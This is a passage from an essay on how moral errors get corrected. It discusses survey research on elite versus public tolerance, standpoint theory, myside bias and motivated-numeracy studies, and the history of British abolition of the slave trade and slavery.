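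In 1964 the political scientist Herbert McClosky reached a similar conclusion about politics. His *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* compared about 3,000 people who had attended the national party conventions with about 1,500 members of the public, and found the politically active group much more committed to democratic rules. McClosky called such people "the major repositories of the public conscience". Femia's *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (1979) questioned whether the survey was sound enough to support that view.

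Paul Sniderman and his colleagues made a different objection in *The Fallacy of Democratic Elitism* (1991). Using large surveys in Canada and the United States, they found that support for civil liberties differed more among elites than between elites as a whole and citizens. How well a country protects dissenters would then depend on which elite wins power. This fits the British vote on hanging, in which most Labour members favoured abolition and many Conservatives opposed it.

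Stouffer's and McClosky's respondents also risked little by supporting free speech, since nobody lost an election over an interview answer. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, tested whether American politicians keep to their principles when their own party stands to gain. He surveyed 486 local officials, 308 state legislators and 1,012 members of the public. They judged proposals that would weaken a minority party, such as letting a governor appoint everyone who draws voting districts. Some respondents, chosen at random, were told that their own party was in charge and would benefit. The others were not told which party was in charge.

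When their own party would gain, support rose by about 17 percentage points among local officials, 12 among state legislators and 11 among the public. The politicians were at least as willing as the public to bend the rules for their own side. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), the legislators' average rose from 0.34 to 0.46 and the public's from 0.44 to 0.56. Legislators who knew that their party would benefit were about as supportive as members of the public who did not know which party would benefit. That comparison is rough because the public judged four proposals and the legislators only two.

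Only 3.7 percent of the local officials the survey company invited completed the survey, and 5.4 percent of legislators replied. The politicians who responded may be more principled than their colleagues, or less busy. When Bram repeated some of McClosky's abstract questions about majority rule and minority rights, politicians still gave more tolerant answers than the public. Schooling and political experience seem to teach people the right general principles, but don't reliably stop them from making exceptions for themselves. Benjamin Lay's opponents, who professed the golden rule and owned slaves, had the same failing.

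### When most objections are wrong

Letting dissenters speak is useful to a ruler only if some of what they say is worth hearing. In the invented society, 980 of the 1,000 fringe causes were wrong. Whether a ruler should ignore them all depends on how much effort it takes to examine a cause and how valuable it is to find a real moral error.

Let *c* be the effort of examining one cause and *V* the value of discovering and correcting one error, measured in the same units. If examiners recognise a correct cause half the time, they find 10 of the 20 correct causes. Examining all 1,000 causes is then worthwhile when 10*V* is greater than 1,000*c*, or *V* is more than 100 times *c*. If 60 causes were right, as in the society that crushed most of its correct dissenters, examiners would find 30, and *V* would only have to be more than about 33 times *c*.

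A factor of 100 is easy to exceed for an error like slavery. A Quaker meeting could have read the Germantown protest in a few minutes and debated it in a few days.

But the calculation assumes that examiners never accept a wrong cause, as legislators did when they listened to eugenicists. If examiners accept 1 percent of the 980 wrong causes, and each mistake does as much harm as correcting a real error does good, the 9.8 mistakes reduce the gain from 10 discoveries to only 0.2*V*. Examining everything is then worthwhile only if *V* is more than 5,000 times *c*. If they accept 2 percent, they do more harm than good even if examination is free.

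A ruler can reduce the danger by trying a reform in a way it can reverse. If a trial reveals each mistake after it has done a tenth of its harm, the total harm from mistakes at an acceptance rate of 1 percent is 0.98*V*, and the threshold falls to about 111 times *c*. Cambridge's examinations for girls and the suspension of hanging were trials of this kind. A state cannot try sterilisation this way because it cannot undo the operation.

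## Why did dissenters see what elites missed?

A ruler who cannot examine every objection would save effort by knowing which objectors are likely to be right. Identifying them requires knowing what advantage, if any, people like Benjamin Lay had over the people who rejected them. Lay had watched slavery on Barbados, owned no slaves, and found a printer who did not need the Quaker leaders' approval. Any of these might explain why he saw the wrong and spoke up. He may also have had no advantage, and most objections may come from ordinary people because there are so many of them.

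### They had seen it or suffered it

People who suffer a practice know things about it that others can learn only from them. The Lancashire cotton workers knew that the men who regulated their work were often their rivals. Beatrice Potter, by her own account, opposed votes for women because she lacked such experience. Other dissenters learned by meeting the people affected. William Edmundson condemned slavery after meeting a ship full of thirsty captives, and John Woolman changed his mind about the colonists' land after he began talking with native people.

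Slaveholders had seen more of slavery than almost anyone else who was free. Planters in Barbados lived among the whippings that horrified Benjamin Lay. George Fox stayed in a slaveholder's house there and never condemned slavery. Some dissenters objected before they had the information. Lizzy Lind af Hageby and Leisa Schartau enrolled at a medical school to watch experiments on animals because they already opposed such experiments.

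Buchanan and Powell reply by developing a point of Anderson's. Unequal power insulates the powerful from dealings in which the oppressed can speak to them as equals, make claims and expect an answer, so the powerful see the suffering without having to respond to the sufferer. Buchanan and Powell's example is a letter from a French aristocrat to her daughter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville. She writes as a thoughtful, loving grandmother, then mentions that after a protest against taxes in the nearby village, the authorities had broken the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She knew exactly what had happened to these neighbours, and thought it a fine example to people who might throw stones into the governor's garden.

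Discrimination can also produce evidence that misleads an honest observer. If a society gives women or Black people only the most basic schooling and confines them to menial work, Buchanan and Powell argue, they have little chance to show what they can do. Everyday experience then seems to confirm that they lack ability, and people use that belief to justify the discrimination. Before Cambridge let girls sit its school examinations, a man who doubted that girls could learn Greek as well as boys had hardly any results that might change his mind. Someone had to try the experiment, and girls and their teachers were the people most likely to demand it.

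### They did not profit from it

The Quaker leaders who suppressed antislavery writing owned slaves, which may well have affected their judgment. John Stuart Mill thought a ruling class could go wrong even without such a motive. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that even if the class in power does not knowingly sacrifice everyone else, "the interest of the excluded is always in danger of being overlooked" when nobody is there to defend it. He added that rulers who do consider that interest see it differently from the excluded themselves.

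Mill's example was the British working class, most of whom could not vote. He admitted that earlier Parliaments had tried to keep wages down by law, but he believed that the members of his own day sincerely wanted to help the poor and willingly gave up money to do so. Yet he asked whether Parliament, or almost any of its members, ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". He wrote that hardly one leading politician doubted that employers were entirely right about strikes, although people who had studied the subject knew that the workers had a serious case. Mill thought that workers were "sometimes quite as near" the truth as their employers, though not usually nearer, and that Parliament ought to listen to them respectfully instead of ignoring them.

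People who profit from a practice have a reason to deny that it is wrong, and people with no stake in ending it have little reason to think about it. Bram's experiment with American politicians gives clearer evidence than any historical case that the prospect of gain can affect judgment, because he chose at random which politicians would learn that their own party stood to gain.

Even so, a person's interests are a poor guide to his or her moral views. Most Britons in the 1770s owned no slaves and still did nothing about slavery. The 104 women who joined Mary Ward's appeal against female suffrage would have gained at least political power from the reform. If "interest" is defined broadly enough, one can always be found after the fact to explain a person's views. For example, someone could say that Britons liked cheap sugar and that Ward's signers valued their standing among powerful men.

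Dissenters have interests too. A cotton worker who wanted a say in factory law also wanted to keep her job and wages, which could distort her view of what the law should be. So Mill's argument supports giving workers a right to be heard, but not to decide the matter themselves.

### They could speak without permission

Many people depend on someone who can punish them for objecting. In 1956, South Carolina barred public employees from belonging to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation. Septima Clark refused to leave it and lost her job after forty years as a teacher. Black ministers paid by their congregations could speak more freely. Similarly, the four Germantown signers lived in an immigrant settlement outside Philadelphia, and Sebastian Lotzer preached to townspeople without holding any church office.

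Independence may make people freer to speak against a wrong without making them more likely to notice it. Richard Hill wrote against slavery when he was a ship captain but seems to have kept quiet about it once he was rich. But people who meet regularly outside an elite's control may also come to think differently. A separate congregation or union gives its members different peers, which could change their views if Tam is right that people take their cues from what their peers expect. Such a group can also try out its ideas. Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that people who experiment with new ways of living together show that there are workable alternatives to norms others see as natural and inevitable. A Quaker farmer who prospered without slaves was evidence against the claim that the colony could not do without them.

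But independence protects mistakes equally well. Lodowicke Muggleton's followers went on meeting in private, without anyone's approval, into the twentieth century. In 1845 Baptists in the American South broke with northern Baptists because a national mission board would not appoint slaveholders as missionaries. Free from outside disapproval, their new convention went on accepting slavery. The Quakers had broken away from the Church of England, yet within fifty years their leaders were stopping members from publishing. Independent groups make a society's opinions more varied, but something else has to sort the good opinions from the bad.

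### There were more of them

Suppose a society of 100,000 people has an elite of 1,000. Suppose also that members of the elite are better judges, so that 1 in 500 of them notices some accepted wrong early, compared with 1 in 2,500 of everyone else. Two members of the elite will notice it early, and so will about 40 other people. If each of them is equally likely to object first, the first objector will come from outside the elite about 95 percent of the time. Members of the elite would have to be 99 times as likely as anyone else to notice the wrong before they made up half of the early objectors.

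Moral progress could nearly always begin at the margins of a society even if each marginal person saw moral questions less clearly than the average member of the elite. This possibility weakens any argument that marginal people see further because so many dissenters were humble. It also fits Stouffer's surveys from the 1950s, which found community leaders more tolerant than ordinary citizens.

Sauer's theory of moral progress explains why the number of people trying new ideas might matter more than anyone's insight. He treats social change as a kind of cultural evolution, in which people try new arrangements and institutions preserve some of the results. He locates progress in institutions rather than in individual minds. A society where many people try many ideas could therefore improve even if nobody was unusually perceptive, as long as it tended to keep the better ideas.

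However, early objectors were not a random sample of the population. Edmundson and Lay had both been to Barbados, and the women who complained about male control of factory work were mostly factory workers. The small size of an elite can also explain why it was not the first to notice a wrong, but not why it failed to act once others had pointed the wrong out. The Quaker Yearly Meeting received the Germantown protest in 1688 and still declined to judge it. Self-interest explains that refusal much better than a shortage of ideas.

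### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory is an attempt to explain in general how a low social position can help people gain knowledge. Feminist philosophers and social scientists developed it from the 1970s, adapting Karl Marx's idea that workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white homes. They saw how the families behaved in private, while the families knew little about their servants' lives.

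The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because those lives raise questions that people in charge do not think to ask. She also wanted researchers to examine their own social position as critically as their evidence. She called this approach "strong objectivity". If every member of a research community shares an assumption, even careful checking of one another's work will not expose it.

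A standpoint, as Harding and the philosopher of science Alison Wylie use the word, is something people achieve by thinking critically about their position, usually together with others who share it. The women who organised the cotton workers' petition, for example, turned private grievances into a claim about how the law treated them as a group. Wylie rejects the common reading of the theory, that the oppressed are always right about their oppression, and denies that all members of a group share some essential outlook. Any advantage in knowledge is limited to particular subjects, and whether it exists in a given case is a question for evidence.

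Critics have asked which standpoint to trust when marginalised people disagree. Elizabeth Cady Stanton, for example, spoke for women but appealed to contempt for Black men in her arguments about the Fifteenth Amendment. The critics argue that if there is a neutral way to decide between rival standpoints, we could use it from the start and would not need standpoint theory, and if there isn't, the choice is arbitrary. Wylie can reply that ordinary standards, such as consistency and fit with the evidence, are enough to compare the rival claims. Marginalised people often contribute the claims themselves, or evidence that nobody else had thought to collect.

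Another critic, the philosopher Cassandra Pinnick, complained in the 1990s that advocates had not tested whether research done from marginal standpoints gave better results. Defenders can point to cases where outsiders corrected a field, but they usually chose those cases because the outsiders turned out to be right, the same selection effect that makes people remember Lay and forget Muggleton.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher sympathetic to the aims of standpoint theory, worries about how people apply it. Institutions that want to hear from an oppressed group tend to listen to members they already deal with, who are often its most privileged. This may have been true of the Wolfenden committee's witnesses. Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably teaches anyone much. Oppression can leave a person without the schooling, time or health to think about its causes.

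### White ignorance

Charles Mills, a Jamaican philosopher, approached the same problem by focusing on the people who fail to see what dissenters see. *White Ignorance* (2007) defines its title term as ignorance caused by white racial domination. This includes both false beliefs and the absence of true ones, on moral as well as factual matters.

White ignorance, as Mills defines it, covers only ignorance in which race plays a part, so a white person who knows nothing about distant galaxies does not have it. Mills did not claim that all white people have it, and he thought that Black people could have it too if they absorbed the same false picture of the world. It also does not require malice. A child who learns history from a book that leaves out slave revolts may sincerely believe that there were none.

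On this account, the powerful lack information partly because their institutions keep it out. Many American states did not let Black people testify against whites in court. Books by former slaves often included letters from white sponsors vouching that the author had written the book. A white reader in such a society could meet plenty of relevant testimony and still discount it, so giving him more would not help much.

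Some philosophers find the idea of white ignorance imprecise. It can refer to a deliberate refusal to know, to habits of thought that people pick up without noticing, or to the effects of schools and courts, and each would need a different remedy. Others object that it makes a white person's rejection of the theory look like evidence for it. The definition does not imply this, because an accuser has to show that the person's belief is false and that racial domination caused it, and could be wrong on either point.

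A more serious difficulty is that many defenders of slavery knew the facts. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which would have been pointless if lawmakers had thought enslaved people could not learn. The lawmakers' problem was how they used what they knew. Self-deception might explain part of this, since a man can act on a fact every day and still avoid thinking about what it implies.

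### Does greater intelligence cure the bias?

Myside bias is the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence, producing arguments or testing ideas. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. A more intelligent elite may therefore not be the best cure for an elite's moral blindness.

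In one of their experiments, some American participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle, and that the United States was considering banning it. About 78 percent favoured the ban. Other participants read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering banning it. Of these, 51 percent favoured the ban. Participants above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

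The researchers found the same thing with other methods. When they asked people for arguments on both sides of a controversial question, most gave more for their own side, whatever their ability. They also looked at 15 policy questions on which people's circumstances or opinions biased their beliefs, such as smokers playing down the harm of second-hand smoke. The bias was not smaller in the more able group on any of the 15.

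Intelligence did help when the experimenters warned people about the bias. In one kind of logic problem, they asked participants to accept that everything people smoke is good for the health, then judge whether it follows that cigarettes are. It does, and more intelligent people were better at saying so. They were better at setting a belief aside when told to, but no better at realising for themselves that they should. Dissenters may therefore help in a way that none of the four explanations includes, by alerting capable people to biases they could correct, as the experimenters' instruction did. But a warning is not always enough. The Quaker Yearly Meeting told its members in 1754 that custom could bias their judgment, and many of them still held slaves in 1776.

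Most participants in these experiments were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the whole population, so an effect of intelligence is harder to detect. A later summary of the research, the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, therefore describes myside bias as "virtually independent of intelligence" only in university samples.

### The dispute over motivated numeracy

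Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues claimed that greater ability can make political bias worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. They then showed each person a small table of results from an invented study.

Some participants saw a table about a cream for skin rashes, which they could read correctly only by comparing proportions. For example, if 200 of 300 people who used the cream got better, and 80 of 100 who did not use it got better, then the cream did not help, even though more users than non-users recovered. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The researchers also swapped the headings, so that the numbers supported the ban in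 some tables and counted against it in others.

The more numerate people read the skin cream table much better than the less numerate. When the table was about guns, people of all abilities tended to find the answer that suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues explained that an ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on the law, but holding the "wrong" opinion may lose that person the trust of their group. More numerate people can use their skill to protect the group's view. This reasoning applies less neatly to a ruler, whose opinions do change the law. But a ruler's moral mistakes mostly harm other people, so a ruler may also suffer little from being wrong.

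Ballarini and Sloman (2017) tried to repeat the result in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. They found that people reasoned in favour of their own side, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. In an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that calling this a failed replication was misleading, because their study differed from the original in the number of participants and in their spread of ability and political views.

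Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a test to meet this kind of objection. They used an American sample of 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the sample was representative enough. Participants saw the original numbers, and the test covered five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But this advantage was the same size for more and less numerate people, and the more numerate did better even when the right answer went against their politics.

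On gun control, the topic Kahan had used, the bias appeared only among the less numerate half of participants, the opposite of what his theory predicts. But the difference between the two halves could have been due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts by independent teams to replicate Kahan's finding. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results.

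Two recent studies point mostly the same way. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in Britain to rate news messages, and concluded that any link between motivated reasoning and the habit of reflecting before answering was probably small. On political topics, reflective people were more likely to be slightly less biased than slightly more biased. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked 1,359 people in Germany to judge whether claims about climate and migration were true. Education was unrelated to how biased people were, while those who knew more about politics were a little more biased. The researchers did not measure intelligence.

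An experiment in Austria, Germany and Britain found some support for Kahan's worry. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people a news quiz and a standard test of abstract reasoning. People with higher reasoning scores were better at telling true news from false, even when it contradicted their opinions, but they were no more or less biased overall. On questions about science and public health, however, better-educated people were more biased. When participants received an informative but sometimes wrong report on the right answers, those with higher test scores were also more inclined to discount it if it contradicted their views on science. Cefala and colleagues suggest that opinions about science matter more to the identity of able people, and that experts may be tempted to discount evidence in the same way.

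Kahan's claim that ability generally makes bias worse has therefore held up poorly. The more modest claim by Stanovich, West and Toplak, that ability does little to reduce bias, has held up better. Even if they are right, a clever person still reaches the right answer more often than an equally biased but less clever person, as happened in Stagnaro's experiment.

These experiments tested judgments about politically disputed facts, such as whether a policy reduces crime, and not moral judgments, such as whether it is right to own another person. A good reasoner can work out the correct reading of a table of crime figures, but people who argue about slavery may not agree on what would settle the question.

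The studies also cover only the normal human range of ability. Stagnaro and colleagues, for example, measured numeracy with nine questions. A flat relationship between people who answer three correctly and people who answer eight is very weak evidence about a far more capable mind, and any extrapolation to a superintelligence would be a guess. The participants were also all people with friends, loyalties and reputations to protect. They differed in ability but had much the same kinds of motive, so the results cannot show how a mind with different motives would judge.

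## Did those in power learn, or were they compelled?

People can sometimes make a biased ruler correct a mistake that they may be unable to argue him out of. An unjust practice may end because rulers are persuaded that it is wrong. They may also give it up under pressure, such as a revolt, a loss of money or a threat to their office, without changing their minds, or they may lose power to people who already opposed it. The new law can be the same in all three cases, but the rulers learn only in the first. Persuasion would also be the only way to change the behavior of a ruler whom nobody could frighten or remove.

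Rulers often show whether they have learned by what they do once the pressure eases. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after a revolt in the richest of them had left it little choice there. In 1802 Napoleon brought slavery back wherever his troops could enforce it. Between 1787 and 1833 Britain ended its slave trade and then slavery in most of its colonies, and it never reversed either step. Persuasion, pressure and replacement all had some part in British abolition.

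### Ending the slave trade

The society that Thomas Clarkson and others formed in 1787 had to make Britons care about people they would never meet. Slavery existed "beyond the line", as people then put it, where moral standards were laxer and violence happened out of sight (Wyman-McCarthy 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). The society circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Clarkson thought it made an "instantaneous impression of horror" on everyone who saw it.

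Persuasion worked even on some people who had taken part in the slave trade. John Newton, who commanded slave ships in the 1750s, was deeply religious and had no scruples about the work. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He confessed his shame in a pamphlet in 1788. By then he had been ashore for more than thirty years and was a clergyman, so he had little to lose by changing his mind.

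Members of Parliament were harder to win over. In April 1791 the Commons rejected William Wilberforce's motion to abolish the slave trade, by 163 votes to 88. A year later, after more than 500 petitions had arrived, it voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually. The House of Lords then let the matter drop. Few of the petitioners could vote, so they had little power to punish members who ignored them. They could show members that many respectable people were ashamed of the trade, which is closer to persuasion than to force.

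The sugar boycott of the same period looks more like economic pressure. William Fox, whose 1791 pamphlet did much to start it, calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. Clarkson estimated that some 300,000 people stopped buying West Indian sugar. Most organisers kept women off the petitions, but women ran many of the households that took part in the boycott. Even so, the boycott probably never threatened the planters' income, because another event was driving up sugar prices.

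In August 1791 enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), a French colony that produced more sugar than any other. Within two years they had destroyed hundreds of plantations, and French officials there had declared them free, partly to win their help against invaders. Britain, one of the invaders, sent an army in 1793 to take the colony and preserve slavery. Disease and the former slaves' armies defeated the British, who left in 1798 after losing more than 10,000 men. Haiti became independent in 1804.

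The revolt at first hurt the British campaign, because planters blamed it on abolitionist talk and a backlash against the French Revolution made reformers look dangerous. Later it helped, because Britain no longer had to fear that France would take over any trade it gave up, and planters had seen how dangerous it could be to import thousands of captives who remembered being free.

In February 1805 the Commons again refused to abolish the slave trade, by 77 votes to 70. Two years later it agreed by 283 to 16. It is unlikely that so many members changed their moral views in two years. William Pitt, the prime minister, had spoken for abolition but never made it government policy. He died in 1806, and his successor, Lord Grenville, made it policy. By then the government had also banned British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which ended much of the trade. The ban's backers had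 presented it as a blow against France. The change of leaders and the war explain the timing better than petitions, which had peaked fifteen years earlier. Even so, Grenville had formed his opinion during the debates of Clarkson's first campaign, so he had been open to persuasion.

### Ending slavery

Most abolitionists expected slavery to wither once planters could no longer buy new captives. Brown writes that as this hope failed, they proposed a register of slaves because they feared that planters were smuggling people in. They then asked for kinder treatment of slaves, and when Caribbean owners would not cooperate, they demanded first gradual and then immediate freedom.

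Even committed abolitionists needed some pressure to change their position. In an 1824 pamphlet, Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker widow in Leicester, called for immediate freedom and a new sugar boycott, while the men who led the national anti-slavery society still wanted gradual change. Women's societies, which supplied a good part of the national society's money, took up her demand, and the one in Birmingham threatened to withhold its donation. In 1830 the national society dropped the word "gradual" from its aims.

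Enslaved people applied much more pressure. In 1823 thousands rebelled in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, believing that the colonists were hiding a grant of new rights. The rebels killed only a few white people, but the authorities killed more than 200 rebels. The British public was most upset about John Smith, a white missionary who died in prison after a court sentenced him to death for encouraging the revolt.

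Just after Christmas 1831, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, led a strike for wages in Jamaica that turned into a rising of perhaps 60,000 people. The rebels killed 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed about 200 slaves, and courts executed more than 300 others, including Sharpe. White colonists then wrecked the missionaries' chapels, and missionaries angered by this returned to Britain to testify before Parliament. Some officials in London concluded that keeping slavery would mean suppressing one revolt after another.

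Earlier revolts had not had this effect. After a large rising in Jamaica in 1760, the island's rulers only made their laws harsher, and nobody in Britain organised to stop them. By the time of Sharpe's revolt in 1831, abolitionists had spent forty years persuading the British public, but Parliament had not gone beyond half-measures. The revolt and the campaign probably would not have succeeded so soon without each other.

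Replacing those in power also mattered. In 1832 Parliament reformed its own elections, abolishing many small boroughs whose seats rich men, including planters, could effectively buy. At least 130 members of the new House had pledged before the election to end slavery. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who had long despised abolitionists, made the same pledge as a candidate in Manchester, and he is a clear case of a politician who yielded without learning. In 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery, and women sent a separate one with some 187,000 names.

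The act that followed freed small children at once and made everyone else "apprentices", who still had to do unpaid work for their former owners. Apprenticeship ended in 1838 after more protests. Ministers had first offered owners a loan of £15 million, but the planters bargained for a gift of £20 million, about 5 percent of Britain's yearly output. The government finished repaying the money it borrowed for this only in 2015. The people the planters had enslaved received nothing. Most owners had not changed their minds about slavery, but accepted payment from a government that others had persuaded, frightened or elected.

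### The manufacturers

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were becoming less profitable and its economy was turning to free trade. Later research showed that slavery stayed lucrative, and Brown notes that the campaign against the trade began when the trade was at its height. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) revive part of Williams's idea in a different form, arguing that industrial growth gave money and influence to manufacturers, who disliked slavery and earned little from it directly. Once the manufacturers campaigned, less powerful people who agreed found it easier to join in.

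They set this out in a simple model. A group values abolition at *v* and would lose income *y* from slavery. Campaigning costs it *c*, and its support raises the chance of success by *d*. It joins if the expected gain, *d*(*v* − *y*), is greater than *c*, that is, if *v* is greater than *y* + *c*/*d*. Suppose *v* is 10, *y* is 6, *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.1. The threshold is 16, so the group stays out. If others join first and the cost falls to 0.3, the threshold drops to 9 and the group joins. A group of planters with the same *v* but a *y* of 12 would never join, however low the cost.

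In the model, no group's values ever change. Quakers campaign first because they care most, manufacturers join once they are rich enough, and the rest of the middle class follows. If the model were a complete explanation, British abolition would be almost entirely a case of replacement, in which power shifted towards people who already held the better view.

To test the link with industry, Figueroa and Fouka collected 12,124 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 and assigned them to about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody recorded how industrial each parish was from year to year, so they estimated it in two ways. One combined the share of a parish lying over coal with the growth of national coal use, and the other combined the number of water mills it had in the fifteenth century with the growth of industrial output. They then compared each parish with itself over time, so that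 a permanent difference, such as unusual devoutness, could not explain the result.

Petitions increased about 19 percent more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21 percent more in parishes with the most water mills than in those with none. These percentages are rough, because at least nine parishes in ten sent no petition in an average campaign year. Allowing for geography, such as terrain and distance from London, reduced the coal effect by about a third and the mill effect by about a fifth. Industrial parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but not more in defence of slavery.

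Old mills might simply have been built in places that were already prosperous, so Figueroa and Fouka used water flow and land slope to predict where mills would stand. The estimated effect then became 15 to 20 times larger. They think this is mostly because the new estimate relies on parishes where mills did lead to industry. But an increase of that size could also mean that hilly, well-watered parishes differed in some other way that encouraged petitioning, such as having more Methodists.

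Parish figures cannot show who signed. Almost all the petitions to the Commons burned with the Palace of Westminster in 1834, but one that Manchester sent to the Lords in 1806 survives, with 2,348 names. Family historians matched some of the names to trade directories and found occupations for 281 people, including 43 manufacturers, 42 textile workers and 23 merchants. Based on a later census, about 8 percent of the town's manufacturers had signed, compared with 0.5 percent of its textile workers. Manufacturers also signed earlier, on page 3 on average, compared with page 5 for people in other known occupations.

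These figures probably exaggerate the manufacturers' share. Trade directories mostly listed people with a business or a fixed address, so many of the 2,000 unidentified signers may have been ordinary workers. Figueroa and Fouka also accept that prominent men may have signed first because of their rank, to encourage others. This doubt applies less to their evidence about the society of 1787. Of 3,463 men prominent enough for an entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, 162 were members. Quakers were the most likely to join, followed by manufacturers, who gave the most money.

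They studied the members of Parliament who voted on the details of the 1833 act. They counted a member as antislavery if he voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship or minimal compensation, and 37.5 percent did. They also checked which members had links to slave ownership.

| Group of MPs | Share with ties to slave ownership | Antislavery voting compared with otherwise similar MPs |
|---|---|---|
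| Manufacturers | 1 of 25 | 27 points higher |
| Merchants | 30 percent | 2 points lower |
| Landed gentry | 15 percent | 1 point lower |
| Men with noble titles | 7 or 8 percent | about 10 points lower |

Only the manufacturers' difference in voting, out of the four, is too large to attribute to chance. Regardless of group, MPs who owned slaves or had ties to plantations were 21 percentage points less likely than others to vote against slavery. Men with titles had fewer such ties than merchants but seem to have been no more supportive of abolition, so money alone does not explain the votes.

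Figueroa and Fouka suggest that the remaining difference was one of values. They counted moral words in parliamentary speeches and found that manufacturers used more words about harm and fairness and fewer about loyalty and authority, even when the subject was not slavery. The method is crude. "Ruin" counts as a word about harm, so a manufacturer who complained that a tax would ruin him would raise his score. When they compared only speeches in the same debate, the difference in word use shrank by almost half and could have been due to chance.

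Manufacturers were not consistently humane. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, published a letter accusing antislavery mill owners of ignoring the children who worked thirteen hours a day in mills near their homes. Figueroa and Fouka acknowledge that abolitionist manufacturers often ran harsh factories, and they have no explanation for why manufacturers held the values they did.

Most manufacturers came from the middle classes, as sons of shopkeepers, craftsmen and similar families, and some belonged to religious minorities that the law had long kept out of office. Only 8 percent of the manufacturers in Parliament had been to Oxford or Cambridge, compared with 37 percent of other members. By 1833 they had only recently joined the elite, and their families had been marginal not long before. Only 25 of them sat in the Commons, too few to pass the act, so their main contribution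 must have been outside the Commons.

Figueroa and Fouka also tested whether pressure from below led members to vote against slavery. Members were no more likely to vote against it if they came from places that sent more petitions, or if they had faced a contested election rather than run unopposed. Local strikes and riots made no clear difference. These tests compare members with one another, so they would miss any pressure that all members felt, such as the alarm over the revolt in Jamaica and the huge national petitions of 1833.

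As of April 2026, Figueroa and Fouka's study was still only a working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issues without peer review. Its strongest result is that industrial areas and industrialists supported abolition more than others did. It provides much less evidence on whether abolition would have failed without their support.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He argues that most people who thought about slavery could see that it was wrong but found ways to live with it, much as many people now think that eating meat is cruel and eat it anyway. He thinks people rarely act on their moral principles. Britons began to act against slavery after the quarrel with the American colonies divided their political elite. Each side blamed the other for slavery, which broke what Brown calls a conspiracy of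 silence that had suited everyone except the enslaved. Without the Revolution, he thinks, American slaveholders would have fought any interference from London, and nobody in power would have had a reason to raise the subject.

Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. He describes Clarkson as an ambitious man in his twenties who saw the cause as a way to make his name. He thinks nearly all the abolitionists had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition. Evangelicals, for instance, wanted to make piety fashionable.

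The philosopher William MacAskill also treats abolition as contingent, but Wyman-McCarthy points out that he puts more weight on the choices of activists, while Brown puts more on the historical moment. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed Brown, argues that if abolition had been inevitable, several lasting campaigns for it should have arisen independently. Many societies kept slaves, but such a campaign arose only once.

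This argument is weaker than it looks, because once Britain had the strongest navy in the world and used it to suppress other countries' slave trades, no other society could develop a campaign entirely on its own. Brown himself says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, but Haiti is an exception, because its people freed themselves while a British army was trying to stop them.

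Brown's account fits much of the evidence from Parliament, where a change of prime minister and a war achieved within two years what twenty years of argument had not. It is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on industry, since coal would have made Britain rich without the American Revolution. Both could be right, if industry created people who were ready to campaign and the Revolution gave them their opportunity. If Brown is right about how many people already saw that slavery was wrong, then most of those in power knew it too but lacked a reason to act, which might not have come for another century.

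### Anderson's case for contention

Elizabeth Anderson thinks those in power had something to learn, and that argument was the wrong way to teach them. If unaccountable power blinds people, as she claims, the powerful will be biased even when they apply a moral principle they sincerely accept.

*Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) examines the American debate over slavery. Abolitionists appealed to the golden rule and to the equality of all people before God, and asked slaveholders to imagine changing places with their slaves. Anderson finds that these arguments rarely worked, because slaveholders accepted the principles but denied that they applied to slavery. In 1822 Richard Furman, a leading Baptist minister in South Carolina, sent the state's governor a defence of slavery that answered the appeal to the golden rule. Furman wrote that a father may want his son to obey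 him without being obliged to obey his son.

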